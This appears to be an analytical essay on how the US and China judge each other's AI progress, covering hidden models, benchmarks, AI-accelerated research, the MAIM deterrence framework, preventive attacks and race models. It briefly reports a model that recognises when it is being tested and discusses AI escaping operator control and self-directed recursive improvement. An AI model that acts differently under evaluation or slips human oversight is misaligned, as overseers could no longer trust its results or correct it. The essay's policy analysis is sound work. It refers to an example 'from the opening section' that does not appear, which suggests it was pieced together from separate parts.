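A developer's released models show only a lower bound on what it can do. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. That argument fails once the unreleased models are counted. Companies may hold a model back to test its safety or to keep an edge over competitors, so even an honest developer can look weaker than it is.

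Test scores are easier to inflate. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and developers choose which results to publish. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reported that when Google announced the model, it published scores that beat its competitors' on many tests. Google gave access only to a small group of testers while it worked with the US government, so nobody else could check the scores. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complains that Google's safety report compared Argon with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. Argon was also more likely than earlier models to recognise that it was being tested, which makes its results harder to interpret.

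Outside testers can correct for some of this, but they don't always agree. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own version. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares how the two versions rated Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Outside estimates put the model on the existing trend in Epoch's index, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and more many-step tasks that a model works through alone, while Epoch's gives more weight to advanced mathematics. Both results could be right, and a government would have to decide which abilities it was worried about.

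Developers give much better evidence of a model's abilities when they publish its weights, because anyone can then test the model and expose exaggerated claims. Leading Chinese companies increasingly release models this way. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) counts this as an advantage for American intelligence. But the weights do not show how many chips the developer used or whether it kept a stronger model for itself. They also reveal almost nothing about military use, since an army can run a downloaded model on its own computers without telling anyone.

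### DeepSeek R1 and the limits of counting chips

Spending is harder for companies to fake than test scores. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). But executives may announce large plans to impress customers, or play them down when investors worry about the return, as some Alphabet investors do. Even an accurate total doesn't show what the money is for. AI Frontiers gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

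In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 required much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets and the technology industry. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication quoted in AI Frontiers, reported that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised", as did many leading AI developers. The publication inferred that American intelligence agencies had not followed up their initial research with a warning about what DeepSeek had achieved.

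That inference may be right, but public surprise is weak evidence of what the agencies knew. They may have written warnings that officials ignored, and officials could have had reasons to claim surprise. The case is stronger evidence about the limits of estimating capability from chip counts. What a developer can achieve in training depends roughly on its compute multiplied by how efficiently it uses that compute. A hypothetical laboratory with a fifth of its rival's chips would match the rival if it used each chip five times as efficiently. An analyst might count the chips correctly and still be wrong about the result by a factor of five.

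Hardware still matters, because a laboratory with both better methods and more chips would do better still, but R1 shows that a low chip count is poor grounds for reassurance. AI Frontiers therefore recommends that analysts also track new algorithms, model designs, more efficient ways of learning from data, staff and energy. Most of these are harder to observe than buildings. Eric Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that researchers keep finding ways to reduce the compute they need, which undermines forecasts based on hardware.

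### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A rival government may care more about the speed of progress than about any single model. If a company's models help it build better ones, a small lead could grow quickly. In the autumn of 2026, leading American companies gave conflicting public evidence on whether this was happening.

On 17 September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" a task when it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records that outsiders cannot check, including Slack messages.

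The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of research speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The share could also rise without research getting faster, for example if researchers spent most of their time waiting for chips.

In October, however, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant speed-up in AI research as a whole and rated the risk of one as low for now. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the details. The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. Google's own index of Gemini's abilities,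 which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant, so the data were too weak either to show an acceleration or to rule one out.

That same month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, went further and partly credited the lab's recent progress to recursive self-improvement. He gave no figure for the size of the effect, as the Hong Kong site unwire.hk notes in *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026).

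Google's October report and Kavukcuoglu's remark could both be true. Google had released more models by the time of the interview, so the facts may have changed. People also use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. The Indian Express defines it as an AI system designing its successor without human help, while Mint's account of the interview describes AI systems that assist in developing later models. The safety report and the interview with the *Financial Times* also have different audiences. A company has less explaining to do if it tells regulators that a risk is low, and it can reassure investors about $205 billion of spending by telling them that progress is speeding up. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that "being at the frontier is priority zero". A foreign analyst can learn little from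 such remarks, because a company can easily make them whether or not they are true.

The best public evidence came from outsiders to whom Anthropic had given access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's data and interviewed its staff between August and October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had replied with little thought and one person's productivity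 is different from how fast a company improves its models. In May, METR (2026) had similarly judged that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence about risk.

Even this evidence is hard for a foreign government to use. Anthropic removed most of the material that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than they should. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Publishing the figures that would best convince a rival might therefore also help it catch up.

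The evidence as a whole makes a real acceleration at Anthropic likely, though its size is uncertain, and is inconclusive about Google. Better public benchmarks would not settle the matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that such benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the research organisation GovAI, suggests tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of research budgets goes to capital, which would include chips. For now, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose. None of the autumn's evidence covered a Chinese laboratory.

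### How far behind is China?

In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some American warnings of an "AI gap" with China were exaggerated. The United States and its allies dominated the supply of chips and the most influential research, and more than 85% of Chinese PhD students in the United States stayed there. The Chinese model R1 still came as a surprise three years later. In late 2026 the best Chinese models that outsiders could test were some months behind the best American ones.

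The gap between countries' AI models is hard to measure exactly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists models by score, date and the developer's country, so countries can be compared, but the scores are uncertain. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154 in November 2025, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. If the best score rose by 15 points a year (an invented figure), that range would cover more than five months of progress, so it could hide much of a gap of a few months.

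Release dates can also mislead, because companies may hold back finished models for different lengths of time. Suppose Chinese companies publish a model six months after American companies publish an equally good one. If the Americans had held theirs back for four months and the Chinese for only one, the real gap would be nine months. If the Chinese had waited longer than the Americans, it would be less than six. The same gap in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the leader doubles its pace, a laboratory that stays six months behind ends up twice as far behind in capability.

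A government that fears surprise will probably focus on the smallest gap between American and Chinese AI that the evidence allows, while one that wants to justify restraint will focus on the largest. American companies seeking public support have reason to describe China as close behind. Chinese developers may want to look strong to customers, but AI Frontiers notes that China could also have reason to appear weaker than it is, because a rival that felt safe would be less likely to sabotage its projects.

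### Can costly signals do better?

Ordinary statements prove little about intentions, so governments may need "costly signals", which a bluffing government would have too much to lose by sending. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. The classification comes from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021).

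| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Over time, whatever it does later | Tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once, but its later conduct can offset them | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

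Patell and Guest examine whether such signals could show that a country would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten its rivals' survival. To illustrate the difficulty with an invented example, suppose that avoiding an attack by a frightened rival is worth 10 to any leading state, and that dominating the rival later is worth another 50 to an aggressive state but nothing to a peaceful one. The peaceful state would give up as much as 10 to reassure its rival, and the aggressive one would give up as much as 60, because it gains more from being left alone. The aggressive state can therefore match any sunk cost that the peaceful one would accept.

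Building testing facilities may show that a government takes accidents seriously, but it doesn't show that its aims are peaceful, because an aggressive state could build them too. Instalment costs, which a state pays over time, have the same flaw, because an aggressive state would keep paying until it had its lead. Accounting for chips could still be useful if the rival learned something from the accounts themselves.

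With a public promise, by contrast, the state is penalized only if it breaks the promise. In the example, the penalty for an aggressive state would have to exceed 50. Patell and Guest doubt that it would be so high. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit, and a state with overwhelming power would have less to fear from foreign anger. Breaking a commitment to test models also brings no penalty unless someone finds out.

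Reducible costs look more promising. If the leading state deposited 60 with a third party and would forfeit it by dominating its rival, even an aggressive state would do better to hold back. The deposit would give both kinds of state a reason for restraint, though it would not reveal which kind had made it. But no government has much experience with such an arrangement, and the gains from dominance might outweigh any deposit. Investment in interpretable models, the CSET example, is less convincing as a signal of restraint, because an aggressive government would also benefit from understanding its AI systems and could recover the cost just as easily.

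Patell and Guest add two problems that affect all four kinds of signal. AI might make a country so rich and powerful that penalties which seem severe today would become trivial. Its leaders' aims might also change, because new people took office or because power changed the ones already there. A sincere signal in 2026 might then reveal little about conduct in 2030. But Patell and Guest think modest signals could still help if a rival doubts that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States would get one, or that it would want to abuse it. A worried government might need only a little reassurance to decide against drastic action.

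Companies and officials also send signals at the same time, and often contradict each other. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Two months later METR found that Anthropic's own progress had roughly doubled in speed. Amodei may have been sincere, since a company can want everyone to slow down without wanting to do so alone. Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators lasting access to its internal systems is better evidence than his call, because the evaluators could catch the company breaking its word. But the plan is little evidence of what the US government would do.

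### Is it an arms race?

Observers disagree about whether to call competition in AI an arms race. Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued against the term in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He relied on the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which competition between two roughly equal rivals makes their military spending grow abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year and sometimes as much as 25%, compared with a normal 4 to 5%. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Scharre also objected to the word "arms", because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

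This test leaves out the companies that do most of the spending. Alphabet's planned spending for 2026 is about 41 times that Pentagon figure. Scharre argues that counting private investment would make the label less accurate, because most of it has nothing to do with weapons. That argument is weaker if armed forces can buy what companies develop, and Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. But companies build data centres largely to win customers and beat each other, so Scharre still has the better case under Wallace's definition, which requires military rivalry to be the cause. Under the looser definition used here, in which states hurry because of what they believe about each other, the label fits to the extent that fear of each other shapes American and Chinese policy.

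Later writers have mostly argued about whether racing makes sense. *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023) has a chapter titled "A race with no winners". Drexler argues in his essay that no state can be confident of winning, partly because it cannot know what a rival has developed in secret or stolen, or how much the rival knows about the state's own work. Politicians have been less doubtful. According to AI Frontiers, Democrats and Republicans generally agreed by 2025 that the AI "arms race" was comparable to the Cold War competition with the Soviet Union.

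Scharre advises governments not to call AI competition an arms race, because a rival that believes it is in a race may cut short its safety tests. The US military has done this even under ordinary deadlines. While developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft, it ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

Officials often use the language of an arms race to get their own side to move faster. In 2020 Will Roper, then in charge of buying equipment for the US Air Force, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China", while many American defence officials were trying to speed up a slow bureaucracy. Chinese readers had no sure way to tell whether such a warning was a plea for faster purchasing or part of a plan to dominate. If such warnings persuade Congress to provide more money, China will have an actual increase in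 US military spending to respond to.

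## Could uncertainty about a rival's AI project lead to an attack?

A government that thinks its rival is about to pull far ahead in AI can speed up its own projects or try to stop the rival's. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary that expects powerful AI to overturn the balance of power could take extreme preventive action, even though AI may never be able to do so. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), from the American policy institute RAND, treats an attack on a competitor's AI industry as a possibility to plan for, whether by military force, cyberattack or other means outside normal peacetime statecraft. The debate about such attacks has so far relied on theory, comparisons with nuclear weapons, and exercises in which experts play the part of governments.

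### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known account of why states might attack a rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that if any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

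The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the argument that a state's rivals have a reason to stop it from building superintelligence. The state could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control of the superintelligence, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a country with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even be able to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. They add that American promises of peaceful intent, for example, would not reassure Russia. This is the commitment problem that Fearon identified as a cause of preventive war, with a very large and sudden shift in power.

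They think a state would most plausibly reach such dominance through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and progress becomes too fast for others to follow. Critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most leading companies are planning for a recursion, and that no state can base its security on the hope that these companies are wrong.

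MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, however, a state would disable a rival's AI project that it feared before the rival had done anything to it. A government considering a bid for dominance would expect to lose its project before it succeeded, and so might never begin. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat could deter even if nobody could tell who had sabotaged the project. They believe that states can carry out the threat because frontier AI projects are currently hard to hide and poorly protected.

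The MAIM proposal includes several measures to make the standoff safer. States would agree on an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps from mild to severe, so that a government could show alarm without starting a war. They would discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, avoid fortifying their projects heavily, and build data centres far from towns. They would also need to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services, at first through espionage and later through verification.

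*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in TIME by the same three authors, puts more weight on American strength. It calls for the United States to expand its capacity for cyberattacks and make clear that it will respond to any destabilising project, and it describes MAIM as a way to keep a strategic advantage. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the United States was building the new capacity to prevent a race or to win it.

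### What each side would have to see

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if each government can tell when the other is getting close to superintelligence. In an AI Frontiers essay on observability, Jason Ross Arnold calls the framework compelling but gives four reasons to expect governments to make mistakes.

Chips and data centres are the most visible measures of progress, but they are poor ones because a laboratory may advance through better algorithms, as DeepSeek did with R1. Progress may also be too fast for analysts to follow. In the most extreme scenario, which Arnold takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days, and a rival would have no time to confirm what was happening.

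A state monitoring its rival may also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models and several more in allied European countries, and some of them spread their work over many sites. He thinks monitoring is easier for China, because Western laboratories guard their secrets badly, while Chinese ones have close ties to a state that faces few limits on counterintelligence at home. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted verification could help once development becomes less centralised. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

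Finally, spying can itself raise tensions. A spy who can see how far a project has come can often steal from it as well, so the target has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. The United States and the Soviet Union tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying, but botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation.

Arnold worries most about a situation in which both governments know their information is bad. Each may fear that the other suspects it of being close to superintelligence and is about to attack, so each may consider attacking first. This could happen even if neither is near a breakthrough.

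Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than MAIM, arguing that states would be tempted to strike early even if nobody had proposed a deterrence framework. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would reduce it, because holding back protects a state only if its rivals can see that it is doing so.

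### When an attack starts to look worthwhile

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose that an attack always succeeds but the attacker loses 10 by carrying it out, while it would lose 40 if the rival came to dominate it. If p is the probability that the rival is sprinting towards a much stronger AI system, a government that holds back has an expected loss of 40 × p, which is greater than the loss from attacking whenever p is above 25%.

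In the example from the opening section, a boom in data-centre construction raised the estimated chance of a sprint from 20% to 27%. That is just enough to make an attack look worthwhile, despite a 73% chance that the rival is innocent. If the government attacked all 66 rivals that showed a boom, it would lose 660 from the attacks to avoid an expected loss of 720, not counting the harm to the 48 innocent targets.

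More generally, let C be the cost of an attack, D the cost of domination and q the chance that the attack works. Attacking looks worthwhile when

p > C / (q × D)

The table applies this rule to the three estimates from the opening section: 6% when the government sees no boom, 27% when it sees one, and 69% when it sees the sharper signal instead.

| Assumptions | Threshold | No boom (6%) | Boom (27%) | Sharper signal (69%) |
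|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack costs 10, domination costs 40 | 25% | hold back | attack | attack |
| Domination costs 200 | 5% | attack | attack | attack |
| Attack works half the time | 50% | hold back | hold back | attack |
| Attack costs 30 | 75% | hold back | hold back | hold back |

Higher stakes make the evidence matter less. If domination would mean a loss of 200, the government attacks even when it sees no boom, so a rival could not protect itself by building fewer data centres. The government has less reason to attack if the attack is unreliable or would itself bring heavy losses.

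The government may also be able to wait. Suppose that 660 rivals show a boom, that 180 of them are sprinting, and that the sharper signal will appear only later, for 90% of the sprinting rivals and 10% of the innocent ones. With the original costs, attacking all 660 immediately would cost 6,600, and never attacking would cost 7,200. A government that waited for the signal would attack 162 sprinting rivals and 48 innocent ones, at a cost of 2,100. It would miss 18 sprinting rivals, at a cost of 720, for a total of 2,820.

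Waiting is therefore by far the best policy if an attack would still work later. It remains better than attacking immediately unless a sprinting rival has more than about a 78% chance of succeeding before the signal arrives. If the loss from domination were 200, this threshold would fall to about 3%. A government that expects enormous stakes and very fast progress will therefore see almost no reason to wait, however weak its evidence.

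Poor evidence also weakens deterrence. If a government attacked after every boom, a rival that gave up its sprint would cut its risk of attack only from 90% to 60%, and might decide that restraint was not worth it. If the government attacked only after the sharper signal, giving up the sprint would cut the risk from 90% to 10%.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), criticized *Superintelligence Strategy* in the same month it appeared. Mazarr later restated the main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published by Geopolitics of AGI. He argues that a threat to attack is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also finds it hard to imagine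 intelligence about the other side's progress that would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

The number of targets an attacker would have to hit depends on its goal. Crippling a country's whole AI industry might well require hitting hundreds, while delaying a single project could require far fewer. But after a delay the rival could try again, probably with better protection, so the attacker would gain less than the simple example assumes.

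Rehman and colleagues also doubt that a threat of sabotage would stop a determined state, even if it believed the threat. A state that halted its project would lose roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful. Threats could steer the state away from the riskiest methods and make it spend research money on protection. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" that it was hostile.

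Fortification is weaker evidence than that. A peaceful state might protect its data centres against criminals, and any state that expects sabotage has a reason to defend itself, whatever its aims. By the logic of Kydd's model, fortifying should count against a state only to the extent that peaceful states do less of it. Fortification could also rule out milder forms of attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, a dangerously unstable situation.

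The two sides also disagree about thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM already has one, which is the use of a huge fleet of AI systems to develop the next generation of AI with no human involvement. They add that deterrence often works without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has taken down the power grid to test how destructive an attack would have to be.

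But a recursion would be harder to notice than a power grid failure because it would happen on a company's own computers. AI could gradually go from leading about a quarter of research, Anthropic's figure for August 2026, to full autonomy without any event that outsiders could see. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years in most projections. If they are right, a worried government would have time to act, but also more time to gather evidence first.

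Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja object that the threat is self-defence, and that the coercive act is the bid for total dominance. But a state building powerful AI may also think it is defending itself, and Jervis's work suggests that its rivals will not see its project as defensive.

### What people do in exercises

RAND researchers are using a game called Breakwater to study when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force against the other's AI projects. They also designed it to explore how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks each side will take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. RAND describes its findings from the first plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

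*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, published by Faster, Please!, describes an exercise that RAND ran six times in 2025 with its own analysts and outside specialists. Some sessions included former senior national security officials. The participants played the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president in an emergency. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that can find and repair software flaws. American spies begin to lose their access to Chinese networks as the flaws disappear. Within a week, cyberattacks hit Taiwan and American banks, factories and telephone networks. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but doesn't prove it.

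Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or to use their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it" because they feared a lasting shift in power. Yet they had no reliable intelligence about what the system could do, or even about how advanced comparable American models were. They also could not tell whether the attacks came from the Chinese government, an AI system outside its operators' control, or someone else. The first thing the Americans had noticed was China repairing its own software, which is about as defensive as a cyber capability can be, but the repairs still removed access that the Americans relied on.

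Leaders' beliefs about what the winner would gain seem to matter a great deal. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another set of RAND exercises, in which players urged more aggressive responses if they thought the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain a lasting advantage. Definitions of AGI vary, but most describe AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of tasks. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, reaches a similar conclusion from theory. The newsletter Import AI quotes its finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable lead for the first to develop it. According to the newsletter, this implies that explaining to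 leaders how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic choices. Root finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, roughly the outcome that the model's incentives most favour. Like any such result, this depends on the payoffs the modeller assigns.

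The exercises are good evidence of which arguments would come up in a crisis, but weak evidence of how often governments would act on them. The players risked nothing, and the designers had put them in an emergency with a Chinese breakthrough already under way. Real governments have sometimes been more careful. In the 1950s, for example, some American officers argued for striking the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, but the United States never attacked.

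### Nuclear weapons and the cost of coming second

All of these arguments depend on how bad it would be to fall behind, and nuclear weapons may make it less bad. A state has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more confident states are in this capability, the less likely they are to use AI in their nuclear forces in ways that could speed up escalation. Horowitz considers AI built for particular military tasks, not AGI, but much the same reasoning applies to attacks on AI projects. A state that could destroy any attacker is dangerous to sabotage and hard to dominate, even for a rival with much better AI.

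In the numerical example, suppose that secure nuclear forces on both sides cut the loss due to domination from 40 to 20 and raise the loss due to an attack from 10 to 15. The threshold rises from 25% to 75%, so even the sharper signal would no longer justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja would object that superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence altogether. Horowitz gives reasons to think this would be difficult, at least for the AI systems he considers. To destroy mobile missile launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them at once across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons and strike before they moved. To follow submarines, it would need huge numbers of underwater sensors and drones, which have limited power and communicate poorly through water. Superintelligent engineers might solve some of these problems, but their country would still have to build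 and deploy the equipment, and its rivals might notice.

Secure nuclear forces reassure a government only if it believes they are secure. Horowitz observes that people often overestimate a new technology early on. A government that believed exaggerated claims about a rival's AI could lose confidence in its submarines even if they were still safe. Hendrycks and Khoja give Russia as an example of a state that might choose preventive war. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world, so it should have less to fear from American AI than most countries do, as long as it trusts that arsenal to survive.

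Governments could also reduce what they stand to lose. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AI development takes. In the podcast RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says that the rivalry is about expectations of the future, which leaves a lot of room for misunderstanding, and that some of the fear is self-induced. A country that believed it could cope with coming second would need much stronger evidence before it attacked.

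Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) that faster development could make the rivalry more stable, because the danger comes largely from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when miscalculation is most likely. A shorter period would leave fewer occasions for a false alarm, but it would also give governments less time to check each alarm. In the numerical example, being able to wait for better evidence spared most of the innocent rivals.

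## Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

Better evidence would spare innocent rivals from attack, but it could also make the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues note in their review of earlier models that when states compete by building up existing kinds of weapons, better information about a rival's strength tends to lower the risk of war. A race for a new technology can also do harm without a war, because the technology may go wrong and hurt everyone. For example, an anthrax leak from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory killed people in Sverdlovsk. A developer can usually go faster by taking fewer precautions, and how many it takes may depend on how close it thinks its rival is.

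### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out a simple model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability x between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest performance, x − s, wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

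A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it would mind a rival's success as much as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Giving up every precaution adds only 1 to performance, so if μ is 3, a weak team often cannot catch a strong one however reckless it is.

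Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. With no information, the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and with public information every team knows everyone's.

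### What happens when both sides can see the gap

If there are two states and both know each other's capabilities, only the gap between their capabilities, Δ, matters. The leader wants to be as careful as it can be without letting the laggard overtake it, so its safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/η.

With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. If the laggard accepts defeat, it gets 0.1 half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.05. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.05. A win would then avoid disaster less than 5% of the time and be worth less than 0.05, so the laggard has no reason to try. If the leader had chosen a safety of 0.6, the laggard could have won with a safety just under 0.15, for an expected payoff well above the 0.06 from losing. The threat of being overtaken therefore keeps the leader at 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of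 disaster.

The result is very sensitive to the gap. When the gap is 0.09, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and a disaster follows 90% of the time, but at 0.9 the leader can take every precaution and still win, so there is no disaster.

With private information, a state doesn't know the gap in capability between itself and its rival, so it cannot respond to it. It chooses a safety of x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1, where x is its own capability, so weaker states take more risk. Disclosure can then raise or lower the risk of disaster. Two states that both have a capability of 1.44 would each choose a safety of about 0.76 without knowing the other's capability, giving a 24% chance of disaster. If they learned that they were level, neither would take any precautions and disaster would be certain. By contrast, a state with a capability of 1 facing one with 0.1 would run a 47% risk if neither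 knew the other's capability, and no risk if both did.

Whether disclosure is good on average depends on how often rivals are evenly matched. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two states, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Enmity (η) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
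| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 0% | 36% | 31% |

Disclosure doubles the risk when capability matters a lot (μ = 3). A disaster is then likely under private information only if both states are weak, which is rare, but under public information it is likely whenever they are close in capability, which is more common. When capability matters less or the states are less hostile, disclosure helps slightly. In the table, lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the risk by 13 to 18 percentage points at a μ of 1.44, where disclosure alone changes almost nothing.

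Throughout, the race is safest when states don't know their own strength. A state that might be ahead or behind gains little on average from taking risks, and it knows that its rival is in the same position. This is hard to turn into policy, because a government that funds AI research will want to know what its money has produced.

### When luck can decide the race

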